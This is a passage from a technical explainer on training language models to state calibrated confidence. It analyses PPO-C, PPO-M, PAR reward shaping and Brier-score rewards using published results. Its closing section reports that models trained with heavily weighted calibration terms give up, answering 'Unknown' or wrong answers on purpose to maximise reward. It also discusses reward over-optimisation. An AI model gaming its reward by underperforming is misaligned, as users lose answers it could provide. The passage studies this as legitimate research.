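with $w = 2$ in the main experiments. The KL penalty and the critic work as before.

Deleting the score means that the reward model never sees the number, so its preference for high numbers can't reach the policy. The last step then gives the number a new effect on the reward. With $w = 2$, the formula simplifies to

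$$r = \Delta + 2s\,(\hat r - \Delta)$$

so the stated confidence acts as a stake in a bet that the answer will score above the recent average. If $\Delta = 1$, the payments are:

| Score of the bare answer | Payment with confidence 0.9 | Payment with confidence 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 2.44 | 1.32 |
| 0.4 | −0.08 | 0.76 |

Higher confidence raises the reward when the answer scores above the average and lowers it when the answer scores below. A response with confidence 0 receives a reward of $\Delta$ regardless of the answer's quality.

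If the policy doesn't state its confidence, PPO-C sets $s$ to 0.5, and the reward is the unadjusted $\hat r$. That is exactly halfway between the rewards for stating 0 and 10, so one of those two always gives at least as high a reward as leaving the number out.

The formula also gives answer quality more weight when the policy states higher confidence. One extra point of $\hat r$ raises the reward by $1 + w(s - 0.5)$, which is $2s$ when $w = 2$. The increase is then 1.8 points at confidence 0.9 and zero at confidence 0. If $w$ were above 2, a policy that stated zero confidence would get a higher reward for a worse answer.

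### Why the average is not a baseline

A baseline subtracts the same amount from every response to a prompt, so it can't change which response earns more. In PPO-C the average multiplies the stated confidence, so it can. For the same answer, the payments for a 9 and a 3 differ by

$$0.6\,w\,(\hat r - \Delta)$$

With $w = 2$ and $\hat r = 1.8$, a confidence report of 9 earns 0.96 points more than the lower report when the moving average $\Delta$ is 1, but 0.24 points less when $\Delta$ is 2. The change in the average reverses which report earns more, even though the answer is the same. PPO then subtracts the critic's prediction, which does not change the difference between the two rewards.

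Averaging the reward over all the responses that state a score shows what PPO-C encourages overall:

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}[\hat r] + w\,\text{Cov}(\hat r, s) + w\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat r] - \Delta\big)\big(\mathbb{E}[s] - 0.5\big)$$

The covariance is positive when the policy states higher confidence after answers that score higher, which is roughly what one would want. The last term rewards high average confidence whenever the mean score is above $\Delta$. It is zero when $\Delta$ equals the current mean score, so writing 10 after every answer then earns no more on average than always writing 0.

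A lagging average leaves some of that term in place. With the 0.9-point lag from the earlier example, raising the average confidence from 0.5 to 1 would add 0.9 points to the average reward. The same lag in an ordinary baseline would only add noise.

### Results against ordinary PPO

Leng and colleagues tested PPO-C on the same two models and six sets of questions as PPO and PPO†. The figures below are averages of their published results over the six sets. Average confidence is again estimated as accuracy plus ECE, and this estimate may be too high if a model is underconfident on some answers.

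| Model and way of answering | Measure | PPO | PPO† | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, direct | ECE | 0.411 | 0.459 | 0.334 |
| | Average confidence | 0.952 | 0.997 | 0.869 |
| | AUC | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Llama3-8B, with reasoning | ECE | 0.298 | 0.348 | 0.208 |
| | Average confidence | 0.942 | 0.987 | 0.867 |
| | AUC | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Mistral-7B, direct | ECE | 0.401 | 0.412 | 0.353 |
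| | Average confidence | 0.958 | 0.966 | 0.905 |
| | AUC | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Mistral-7B, with reasoning | ECE | 0.337 | 0.333 | 0.296 |
| | Average confidence | 0.970 | 0.971 | 0.938 |
| | AUC | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

PPO-C also had a lower ECE than PPO† in all 24 comparisons. Its average accuracy stayed within 0.015 of ordinary PPO's in each of the four settings, so it lowered ECE without a meaningful loss of accuracy. The reduction in ECE was larger for Llama, which PPO† had also damaged more. Each setting again has one training run and no error bars, but a reduction this consistent across two separately trained models is unlikely to be due to chance.

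### Did the numbers become more informative?

Confidence scores were more informative under PPO-C than under PPO†, but in three of the four settings they were no better than under ordinary PPO. Leng and colleagues write that PPO-C consistently achieves a higher AUC, but their table shows a higher AUC than ordinary PPO in 16 of 24 comparisons, including all six for Mistral with reasoning. On TruthfulQA with direct answers, the Llama model's AUC was 0.486, so its confidence was slightly higher on wrong answers than on right ones.

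The PPO-C Llama model could have achieved nearly all of its reduction in ECE without distinguishing between answers. If it had given the same answers but written 0.87, its average confidence, after every one, its average ECE would have been 0.346 with direct answers and 0.212 with reasoning. The actual figures were 0.334 and 0.208. The model's own numbers did carry some information, since their AUC was above the 0.5 that a constant would give.

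The reductions were not largest where the model was most overconfident either:

| Test set, Llama3-8B with direct answers | Accuracy, PPO-C | Average confidence, PPO† | Average confidence, PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.105 | 1.000 | 0.907 |
| SciQ | 0.906 | 1.000 | 0.938 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.770 | 0.997 | 0.816 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.446 | 0.988 | 0.794 |
| Object Counting | 0.509 | 1.000 | 0.950 |
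| Professional Knowledge | 0.480 | 0.996 | 0.812 |

The model's confidence fell half as much on GSM8K, where it was nearly always wrong, as on CommonsenseQA, where it was usually right. The low ECE on CommonsenseQA, 0.046, is therefore partly luck. An average confidence near 0.8 happens to be close to the model's 77% accuracy on that test.

With an up-to-date average, PPO-C pushes confidence up after good answers as often as it pushes it down after poor ones. Confidence still falls overall, probably because the policy starts near the top of the scale. Suppose the policy writes 9 after 95% of its answers and 3 after the rest, and training then raises the log-odds of the 9 by 2 after answers that score above average and lowers them by 2 after the others. The share of 9s rises to 99% in the first group and falls to 72% in the second. If the groups are equally large, the overall share drops to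 86%.

This separation raises the AUC only if answers that score above the average are also more likely to be correct. If the reward model's scores are only weakly related to correctness, or the policy can't predict them, confidence falls but the AUC doesn't change, which matches most of the results.

### What happens when the average stops moving

One experiment varied the weight $\alpha$ given to each new batch, which was $0.1$ in the main runs. With $\alpha = 0$, the average stays at its starting value, the reward model's mean score on the evaluation set from its own training. With $\alpha = 1$, the average equals the mean of the current batch. All three runs used Llama3-8B with $w = 2$, and the table gives their ECE with direct answers.

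| Test set | Fixed ($\alpha = 0$) | Moving average ($\alpha = 0.1$) | Current batch mean ($\alpha = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.883 | 0.803 | 0.866 |
| SciQ | 0.097 | 0.032 | 0.037 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.225 | 0.046 | 0.082 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.550 | 0.349 | 0.385 |
| Object Counting | 0.495 | 0.441 | 0.490 |
| Professional Knowledge | 0.488 | 0.332 | 0.381 |
| Average | 0.456 | 0.334 | 0.373 |

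The fixed reference point removed the whole benefit. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy plus ECE was 0.997, the same as under PPO†, so the model again wrote 10 after nearly every answer. This sum averaged 0.996 over the six datasets, and the AUC fell back to 0.51.

The formula for the average reward may explain why. PPO raises the scores of the policy's answers, and the evaluation set presumably contained rejected responses as well as chosen ones, so the policy's scores may have been above $\Delta$ from early on. Once they are, high confidence increases the reward for nearly every answer. Suppose $\Delta$ stays at 1 while the policy's scores rise to between 1.5 and 4.5. Even the lowest-scoring answer then receives a reward of 2.0 with confidence 1 and only 1.2 with confidence 0.2. If $\Delta$ had risen to 2.5, the same answer would receive 0.5 with confidence 1 and 2.1 with confidence 0.2. Leng and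 colleagues do not report how the scores moved relative to $\Delta$, so this explanation is an inference.

In the fixed run, PPO-C deleted the numbers before scoring, so the reward model's bias toward high numbers had no effect, yet the policy still became as overconfident as under PPO†. Hiding the number from the reward model is therefore not enough to prevent overconfidence if the rest of the reward calculation favours high numbers.

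The control suggested earlier, which deletes the confidence number and doesn't adjust the reward any further, would be PPO-C with $w = 0$. It would show how much of PPO-C's benefit comes from the adjustment. Leng and colleagues don't report results for any $w$ below 0.5.

### Why was the moving average better than the batch mean?

The moving average also beat the current batch mean on all six sets, which is harder to explain. When scores rise, a moving average lags below the current mean, which should favour higher confidence. The batch mean doesn't lag, so it should have produced the less overconfident model.

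Batch size may be the reason. The runs collected 512 responses per round and processed them in micro-batches of four. The description of PPO-C mentions only "the batch mean", without specifying whether this is the mean over all 512 responses or over each micro-batch, or whether it includes responses to prompts that did not ask for confidence. The mean of 512 scores has a standard error of only about 4% of the standard deviation of individual scores, so smoothing it further should make little difference.

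In a mean of four scores, each response's own score makes up a quarter of the mean, so the expected gap between $\hat r$ and $\Delta$ shrinks by a quarter. With $\alpha = 1$, this would be like lowering $w$ from 2 to 1.5, and a lower $w$ gives a higher ECE. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a response's own score would make up only 2.5% of the average. The results therefore fit small batches better than large ones, although a chance difference between two training runs could also explain them.

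Anyone reproducing PPO-C would first need to settle which batch to use, because the choice also determines how quickly the average adapts. If the average updates once per round, its starting value still has 35% of the weight after ten of the 40 rounds, and a poor one could favour high or low confidence for much of the run. If it updates with every micro-batch, the starting value's influence fades within the first round.

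### Raising the stake

A larger $w$ gives the stated confidence more weight. Increasing $w$ improved calibration but seemed to slightly reduce general ability, which Leng and colleagues measured with MT-Bench and Arena-Hard.

| $w$, Llama3-8B | Average ECE, direct answers | Average confidence | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.410 | 0.949 | 8.03 | 14.7 |
| 1.0 | 0.370 | 0.906 | 7.91 | 13.8 |
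| 2.0 | 0.334 | 0.869 | 7.87 | 13.7 |

Ordinary PPO scored 8.00 on MT-Bench and 14.6 on Arena-Hard. PPO-C with $w = 0.5$ matched it on both tests and on average ECE. With $w = 2$, PPO-C had clearly lower ECE but slightly lower scores on both tests.

The trade-off is plausible, since a large $w$ makes the reward depend more on the bet and changes how much a better answer raises the reward. But MT-Bench has only 80 questions, and a difference of 0.16 points between single runs is weak evidence. Both runs with $w = 2$ and a different $\alpha$ scored 7.97, which is closer to ordinary PPO's score. The Mistral model trained with $w = 2$ scored higher than ordinary PPO on both tests (7.92 against 7.84, and 11.4 against 10.5).

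Raising $w$ did not always improve calibration. On SciQ, the ECE fell from 0.070 to 0.009 when $w$ increased from 0.5 to 1, but rose to 0.032 at $w = 2$. The model answered about 90% of these questions correctly, so its confidence had probably dropped below its accuracy at $w = 2$.

### A threshold in place of a difference

Leng and colleagues also tried a variant in which the moving average decides only whether an answer counts as good or poor. The size of the adjustment comes from the score itself:

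$$r = \begin{cases} \hat r + \gamma & \text{if } \hat r \ge \Delta \\ \hat r - \gamma & \text{if } \hat r < \Delta \end{cases} \qquad \gamma = w\,|\hat r|\,(s - 0.5)$$

At equal values of $w$, it performed about as well as the original. At $w = 0.5$ its average ECE was 0.390, compared with 0.410 for the original, and at $w = 1$ both averaged 0.370. The variant's MT-Bench score fell from 8.05 to 7.76 between those two settings. (The results for $w = 0.5$ also appear, identical to the last digit, in a table about PPO-M, where they differ from the main PPO-M results. One of the tables probably contains a copying error.)

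The variant has two drawbacks in principle. Multiplying by $|\hat r|$ makes the stake depend on how far a score is from zero, but pairwise comparisons do not determine where zero is. An answer that scores 0.01 has almost nothing at stake, however far that score is from the average. The reward also jumps at the threshold. With $\Delta = 1$, $w = 0.5$ and full confidence, a score of 1.01 gives a reward of 1.26, and a score of 0.99 gives 0.74.

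That jump makes the variant more sensitive to noise in $\Delta$, because a small error can turn a bonus into a penalty. In the original formula, noise in $\Delta$ that is unrelated to the response averages out. When the current batch mean was the threshold, the variant's average ECE rose to 0.434, close to the 0.449 of a fixed threshold, so most of the benefit was gone. The original formula lost only about a third of its benefit from the same change. This also hints that the batches were small, since the mean of 512 scores would be too stable to put many answers on the wrong side of the threshold.

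So the moving average mattered in both versions, but its effect on general ability is less clear. Leng and colleagues write that holding the average fixed also lowered MT-Bench scores, but their table shows this only for the threshold variant, where the score fell from 8.05 to 7.79. With the original formula, the score was higher with a fixed average (7.97) than with a moving one (7.87).

### One average for every prompt

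PPO-C compares every answer's score with the same moving average, $\Delta$, for all prompts. Scores for different prompts have no common zero, so an answer may score above $\Delta$ only because the reward model gives higher scores to answers to that kind of prompt.

Suppose the reward model gives 4.4 to a right answer and 3.6 to a wrong one on a medical question, and 1.4 and 0.6 on a maths question. With $\Delta = 2.5$ and $w = 2$, the payments are:

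| Answer | Score | Payment with confidence 1 | Payment with confidence 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, right | 4.4 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| Medical, wrong | 3.6 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Maths, right | 1.4 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| Maths, wrong | 0.6 | −1.3 | 2.5 |

The wrong medical answer gets a higher reward with full confidence than with zero confidence, while the right maths answer gets a higher reward with zero confidence. The policy would learn to state high confidence on medical questions and low confidence on maths questions, even though the reward model ranks the answers to each question correctly. These per-question offsets cancel out of the expected update in ordinary PPO, but not in PPO-C, where they multiply the stated confidence.

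The uneven changes between test sets would fit this problem. If the reward model gives high scores to arithmetic, confidence would stay high on GSM8K and Object Counting. But the Llama model was also most confident on those two sets before PPO, which could explain the same pattern.

Replacing $\Delta$ with the mean score of several answers to the same prompt would remove the offset, but the result would then reflect whether an answer is better than the policy's other attempts. On an easy question where every attempt is right, the scores would all be near their mean, so the reward would do little to encourage high confidence.

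PPO-C also removes only the stated confidence number. If the reward model penalises "I'm not sure" in the answer's text, that penalty remains in $\hat r$, and PPO-C multiplies it by $2s$. A one-point penalty becomes 1.8 points at a stated confidence of 0.9. PPO-C multiplies biases towards length or agreement with the user by the same factor. Leng and colleagues measured only stated numbers, so their results do not show whether the wording of answers became more or less confident.

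### Why the best report is 0 or 10

Even with a perfect reward model and no offsets, PPO-C would not reward the policy for stating its true probability of being right. For any given answer, the reward is linear in $s$, so the expected reward is highest at a confidence of 10 if the answer's expected score is above $\Delta$, and at 0 if it is below. PPO-C's reward is therefore not a proper scoring rule, for the same reason as the reward $1 - |c - z|$ discussed earlier.

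To see this without the complications of a learned reward model, suppose that $\hat r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The average $\Delta$ then settles at the policy's overall accuracy $a$. For an answer with probability $p$ of being correct, the expected payment with $w = 2$ is

$$a + 2s\,(p - a)$$

If the policy is right 80% of the time overall, it gets the most reward for an answer that is 70% likely to be correct by stating a confidence of 0. If it is right only 10% of the time, it gets the most reward for an answer that is 20% likely to be correct by stating a confidence of 10. The best confidence to state depends on whether the answer is more likely to be right than the policy's answers usually are, so a reader who took it as a probability would be badly misled in both cases.

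Full convergence could therefore make calibration worse. Suppose a policy is right on 90 of 100 questions, and the reward model scores every correct answer above every incorrect one. If half the answers score above the average, the policy should write 10 after those 50, which are all correct, and 0 after the other 50, of which 40 are also correct. The AUC would be a respectable 0.78, but the ECE would be 0.4.

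The KL penalty would soften these extremes only slightly. At the Llama setting of $\beta = 0.01$, if an answer scores just 0.1 points above the average, the odds of writing a 10 rather than a 9 are multiplied by $e^2$, or 7.4, at the optimum. The short training run better explains why the models still wrote intermediate numbers on average. Forty rounds moved the Llama model's confidence from near certainty to about 0.87, which happened to be closer to its accuracy on every set of questions except perhaps SciQ. A longer run could push confidence below accuracy on the easier sets, but Leng and colleagues did not test one.

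Replacing the linear term added to $\hat r$ with a curved one would remove the incentive to go to extremes. For example, the new term could be a positive multiple of $-(s-z)^2$, where $z$ is 1 if the answer scores above $\Delta$ and 0 otherwise. As with the Brier score, the policy would then do best by stating its probability that $z = 1$, which is still the probability of an above-average score. Getting it to state the probability of a correct answer would require training data that shows which answers are correct.

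PPO-C's advantage is that it needs no such labels, so it also works on open-ended requests that have no single right answer. An alternative is to train the model directly for calibrated confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning designed for this substantially improved calibration, and that the improvement carried over to tasks outside the training data without further fine-tuning.

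## Can the reward model be repaired, or its scores reshaped, before PPO uses them?

Retraining the reward model can reduce overconfidence, but it doesn't always remove it. Leng and colleagues tested one such method, PPO-M, and a Llama model trained with it still gave about 92% confidence on questions it got right 54% of the time. Reshaping the scores makes PPO more stable but doesn't remove the reward model's tendency to score confident answers higher. Calibration improved most when accurate confidence was rewarded directly, which requires someone to know the right answers.

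| Approach | What it changes | Labels it needs | What it leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the reward model | How it scores confidence numbers | Which of two responses people preferred | Raters' mistakes, and biases towards wording or length |
| Reshape the score | The size of differences between scores, and the prompt-level offset | None beyond those used for the reward model | Any bonus that differs between responses to one prompt |
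| Reward calibration directly | The reward itself, which now depends on correctness | The correct answers | Tasks whose answers nobody can check |

### Retraining the reward model

PPO-M fine-tunes an existing reward model to favour high numbers after good responses and low numbers after poor ones. Leng and colleagues collected preference pairs from 12 public datasets, about 2,500 from each, and added the instruction to state a confidence score. They then made two copies of every response, one ending in a random high number $h$ (7 to 10) and one in a random low number $l$ (0 to 3). The loss is

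$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_{\text{chosen}},h) - R(x,y_{\text{chosen}},l)\big) - \log \sigma\big(R(x,y_{\text{rejected}},l) - R(x,y_{\text{rejected}},h)\big)$$

Where a dataset included grades for its responses, the training data kept only pairs with a large gap between the grades. In one maths dataset, the two responses in a close pair often reach the same answer by different methods. Training on those pairs with this loss would have taught the reward model to favour low confidence after a correct answer.

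Both terms compare a response with itself, so any amount added to a response's score regardless of its number cancels out. The loss therefore doesn't require the chosen response to score above the rejected one, and PPO-M relies on the ranking ability that the reward model already has. That ability survived the retraining of the Llama reward model, as these percentages from its RewardBench results show:

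| Comparison | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response beats rejected one, no numbers | 82.7% | 82.0% |
| High number beats low number after a chosen response | 97.5% | 64.2% |
| High number beats low number after a rejected response | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Rejected response with high number beats chosen one with low number | 51.7% | 30.9% |

The retrained model no longer favours high numbers regardless of the response. But it favours the appropriate number (high after a chosen response, low after a rejected one) only 63% of the time, up from 52% before retraining.

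This is a harder task than ranking, because the reward model must judge whether a response is good without a second response to compare it with. Suppose that responses of a certain kind were the chosen ones in a share $p$ of the training pairs. The loss is then lowest when the high number leads the low one by

$$R(x,y,h) - R(x,y,l) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This lead is positive only if $p$ is above one half, so the reward model gives high confidence the higher score when a response looks more like the chosen responses in its data than the rejected ones. Chosen responses need not be correct, and if raters preferred fluent errors, the retrained reward model would give high confidence the higher score after fluent errors.

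The policy also has no incentive to state $p$. At $p = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the optimum multiplies the odds of the high number by $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300. As with PPO-C, full convergence would push the numbers to one end of the scale or the other. But the loss never compares 10 with 7, so it gives the policy no particular reason to prefer 10. On TruthfulQA, Leng and colleagues found that the PPO policy favoured 10 and the PPO-M policy favoured 9.

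### How well did PPO-M work?

PPO-M had a lower ECE than ordinary PPO in 23 of 24 comparisons and a lower ECE than PPO† in all 24. The table shows the published results averaged over the six test sets, with average confidence again estimated as accuracy plus ECE.

| Model and way of answering | ECE, PPO | ECE, PPO† | ECE, PPO-M | Average confidence, PPO-M | AUC, PPO | AUC, PPO-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
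| Llama3-8B, direct | 0.411 | 0.459 | 0.375 | 0.919 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Llama3-8B, with reasoning | 0.298 | 0.348 | 0.256 | 0.916 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Mistral-7B, direct | 0.401 | 0.412 | 0.327 | 0.885 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Mistral-7B, with reasoning | 0.337 | 0.333 | 0.272 | 0.906 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Average accuracy was at least as high as under ordinary PPO in all four settings. PPO-M and PPO† were intended to differ only in the reward model, so the comparison between them is good evidence that the reward model's bias caused some of the overconfidence. PPO-C did better than PPO-M for Llama and slightly worse for Mistral.

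The confidence numbers fell but did not become much more informative. AUC rose in 13 of the 24 comparisons with ordinary PPO and fell in 11. A reward model that picks the appropriate number only 63% of the time can't give the policy much information about when to be confident.

PPO-M may also share a weakness with the frozen version of PPO-C. Its standard for a good response comes from the calibration data and stays fixed during PPO. If the policy improves until most of its answers resemble the chosen responses in that data, expressing high confidence will earn a higher reward for most of them. Leng and colleagues did not track whether this happens.

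General ability changed little. The Llama model scored 8.05 on MT-Bench and 14.1 on Arena-Hard, compared with 8.00 and 14.6 for ordinary PPO. Adding the instruction to state confidence to more of the training prompts did not reliably improve calibration. When Leng and colleagues raised the share of single-turn prompts with the instruction from 25% to 50% and then 100%, average ECE went from 0.375 to 0.398 to 0.364, while the MT-Bench score fell from 8.05 to 7.88 to 7.74.

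### Variations on PPO-M

Combining PPO-M with PPO-C worked worse than using either alone. With direct answers, the combined Llama model had an average ECE of 0.436, higher than PPO-M (0.375), PPO-C (0.334) and ordinary PPO (0.411). With reasoning, its ECE was 0.282, lower than ordinary PPO's but higher than that of either method alone. PPO-C deletes the confidence number before scoring, and Leng and colleagues suspect that a reward model retrained only on responses with numbers scores answers without them poorly. This is plausible because the retraining loss does not constrain the part of the score that stays the same when the confidence number changes.

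Leng and colleagues also tried adding the ordinary ranking loss during retraining, but the table comparing the two versions contains an error. Its row for PPO-M's loss alone exactly repeats the results of PPO-C's threshold variant at $w = 0.5$. PPO-M's own results, reported elsewhere in the paper, have an average ECE of 0.375, compared with 0.453 when the ranking loss is added. If the two runs are otherwise comparable, adding the ranking loss removed nearly all of PPO-M's improvement over PPO†. Leng and colleagues do not explain why, and with one run of each, the difference could partly be chance.

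Adding the same loss to DPO lowered average ECE with direct answers from 0.498 to 0.329 for a Llama model and from 0.395 to 0.264 for a Mistral model. Further ordinary DPO on the same data lowered it only to 0.488 and 0.325, so the extra data alone does not explain the improvement.

Like PPO-C, PPO-M corrects only the confidence number, so it would not remove a reward model's penalty on phrases like "I'm not sure". The repair by Fein and colleagues targets those phrases.

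### Reshaping the score

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, leave the reward model alone and transform its output. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), has the reference model answer the same prompt and gives the policy the reward

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \sigma\big(R(x,y) - R(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this is the probability that a person would prefer the policy's response to the reference response. By default, PAR averages this probability over ten reference responses per prompt, but one was enough for good results.

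The subtraction cancels the prompt-level offset, because both scores contain the same $c(x)$. The sigmoid then keeps the reward between 0 and 1. A response that scores 10 points above the reference gets almost the same reward as one that scores 5 points above it, so the policy gains little from extreme scores. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so the differences start near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest and learning is fastest.

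Bounded rewards also make returns easier for the critic to predict. Fu and colleagues prove a limit on the variance of the returns, but it is a million at the discount factor they use (0.999, which slightly shrinks later rewards). A more useful limit applies to the score's contribution to the return, which lies between 0 and 1 and so can't have a variance above 0.25.

### Why the confident answer still earns more

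PAR never changes which of two responses to a prompt earns more. The reference scores are the same for both, and the sigmoid always increases, so a confident response that had the higher raw score also has the higher reshaped reward. The lead does get smaller. Take the earlier example of two equally common endings, where a 9 scores 0.1 points higher than a 3. Fu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.005, which would give the following optimum:

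| Score of the answer ending in 3, relative to the reference response | Lead of the 9 after PAR | Share of 9s at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.025 | 99.3% |
| 2 points higher | 0.010 | 88% |
| 4 points higher | 0.002 | 58% |

When an answer is about as good as the reference response, the bias still has almost its full effect. The effect weakens for answers that score far above the reference, but real differences in quality also affect the reward less there, so PAR doesn't separate high scores earned through quality from those caused by bias.

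Replacing the moving average in PPO-C with PAR's reference score would remove PPO-C's prompt-level offsets. But the reference model is frozen, so the policy would probably become overconfident again, as it did when PPO-C's average stopped moving.

### What PAR did in experiments

Fu and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 examples and compared PAR with seven other methods. DeepSeek-V3 judged the results against the starting model. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and scores on MT-Bench for the main cases.

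| Method | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Running mean subtracted, divided by running standard deviation | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Average of five reward models' weights | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Score rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
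| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Ordinary PPO collapsed completely, and so did the version with reward normalisation. Clipping the reward also failed, so a bound was not enough by itself. Clipping may have failed because its limits follow the running mean and can rise along with inflated scores.

Some of PAR's advantage may come from effectively strengthening a weak KL penalty. The penalty's weight, $\beta$, was 0.005, a tenth of what Huang and colleagues used, and Fu and colleagues found that raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1 improved ordinary PPO's win rate. The sigmoid's slope is at most a quarter, so PAR divides every small difference in score by at least four, which is like multiplying $\beta$ by at least four.

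In later experiments with four base models, PAR prevented collapses in Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B but made little difference for Qwen3-4B, which was stable without it. It also helped less under GRPO. Fu and colleagues attribute this to GRPO having no critic for PAR to stabilise, though GRPO's group standardisation would also undo much of PAR's compression of the rewards. They acknowledge that PAR barely improves the best checkpoint of a run. Its main advantage is that a developer who stops training late still gets a good model.

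None of this measures overconfidence. To reduce noise, Fu and colleagues removed from the main dataset every example in which either response contained the word "confidence", so the reward model had almost no chance to learn how to score a confidence number.

### Reward models that estimate their own uncertainty

Another way to adjust the score is to lower it more when the reward model is more uncertain. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), the reward model outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each response instead of a single score. Its uncertainty $u$ about a response is the average overlap between that response's reward distribution and those of other responses. PPO then uses the mean minus $\lambda u$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

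With a 3-billion-parameter policy, this delayed over-optimisation from about training step 1,500 to about step 3,000. A second reward model, trained on held-out preference data, served as the measure of true quality.

The penalty is unlikely to remove a consistent bias in the reward model. When Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the training labels, uncertainty rose until about half were reversed and then fell, so a model trained on mostly reversed preferences was wrong with low uncertainty. The Llama reward model's preference for high numbers looks just as consistent. A request for a confidence score might be unfamiliar enough to raise $u$, but it would probably raise it about equally for the 9 and the 3, so the penalty would not change the gap between their scores. Sun and colleagues did not test confidence scores.

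### Paying for calibration directly

If the correct answers are known, a developer can reward calibration without relying on a reward model. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add the Brier-score reward to a point for a correct answer. With stated confidence $c$ and outcome $z$, as before, the reward is

$$r = z - (c-z)^2$$

For an answer with probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward simplifies to

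$$\mathbb{E}[r] = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The second term is zero when the model states its true probability. The first term grows with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require the model to combine facts from several paragraphs. To make some questions much harder than others, they removed both relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions, one from another third, and none from the rest. The comparison model received a reward only for correctness and did not state its confidence until evaluation.

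| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUC, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | ECE, six other tests | AUC, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The correctness-only model's accuracy and ECE add up to 1.00 on both sets of tests, so it must have given almost every answer with near-certain confidence. Adding the Brier term lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on HotpotQA and nearly eliminated the calibration error. The AUC also rose well above chance, a level PPO-M and PPO-C rarely reached.

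The other six tests are a fairer comparison with PPO-M, because Leng and colleagues also evaluated PPO-M on tasks unlike its training data. Calibration still improved a great deal on those six tests, though an ECE of 0.21 is far from calibrated. The models and tests differ, so these figures don't rank the methods precisely.

One alternative is to train a second model to predict whether the answering model is right, leaving the answering model unchanged. In the same study, this classifier had an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA but 0.24 on the other tests, with an AUC of only 0.58. This approach also requires running two large models. For models trained on maths problems, adding the Brier term lowered ECE on maths tests from 0.26 to 0.10.

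### Rewards that make wrong answers pay

A calibration reward can encourage a model to give wrong answers on purpose. If the Brier reward is used alone, a model can get the highest possible reward, zero, by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence. If it instead tries to answer correctly, with probability $p$ of success, and reports $p$ as its confidence, its expected reward is $-p(1-p)$, which is below zero unless $p$ is 0 or 1.

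A point for correctness fixes this only if the calibration term isn't too heavy. If the Brier term has weight $k$, an honest attempt earns on average

$$p - k\,p\,(1-p)$$

which is negative when $p$ is below $1 - 1/k$. With $k = 1$ that never happens. With $k = 2$, the model does better by giving up on any question that it has less than an even chance of answering correctly.

Tan and colleagues derive a general test of whether a model gains from being right. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a correct answer at stated confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for an incorrect one. If the model's probability of being correct is $p$ and it states $c = p$, its expected reward is $p f(p) + (1-p)g(p)$. Under a proper scoring rule, small changes in $c$ around $p$ have no first-order effect on expected reward, so the slope of this reward with respect to $p$ is $f(p) - g(p)$. The model therefore gains from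 being right as long as a correct answer earns more than an incorrect one at the same stated confidence. Since $f$ rises with confidence and $g$ falls, it is enough to check that a correct answer earns no less than an incorrect one at zero confidence.

They then trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO under different rewards, leaving out the division by the group's standard deviation. These are its accuracies on a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random:

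| Reward | Giving up pays when $p$ is below | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness plus Brier | Never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness plus twice Brier | 0.50 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 0.65 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier only | 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the double Brier term, accuracy was 16% lower on easy questions and 54% lower on hard ones than with training on correctness only. The model was evidently not attempting questions it was likely to get wrong. Some responses said only "Unknown", with a confidence of 0.

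The double Brier term barely affected accuracy on BigMath, a collection of maths problems, even though the model solved only about a third of the hard ones. On DeepMath, another such collection, the same term reduced accuracy to almost zero at every level of difficulty.

"Unknown" with zero confidence can be an honest reply to a question the model can't answer, and in a medical setting it may be the best one. But the model trained on DeepMath also abstained on easy problems, which it could solve about half the time when trained with a safer reward. A developer who wants abstentions would do better to set the threshold directly, as in the scoring proposed by Kalai and colleagues, than to let the weight on a calibration term determine it.

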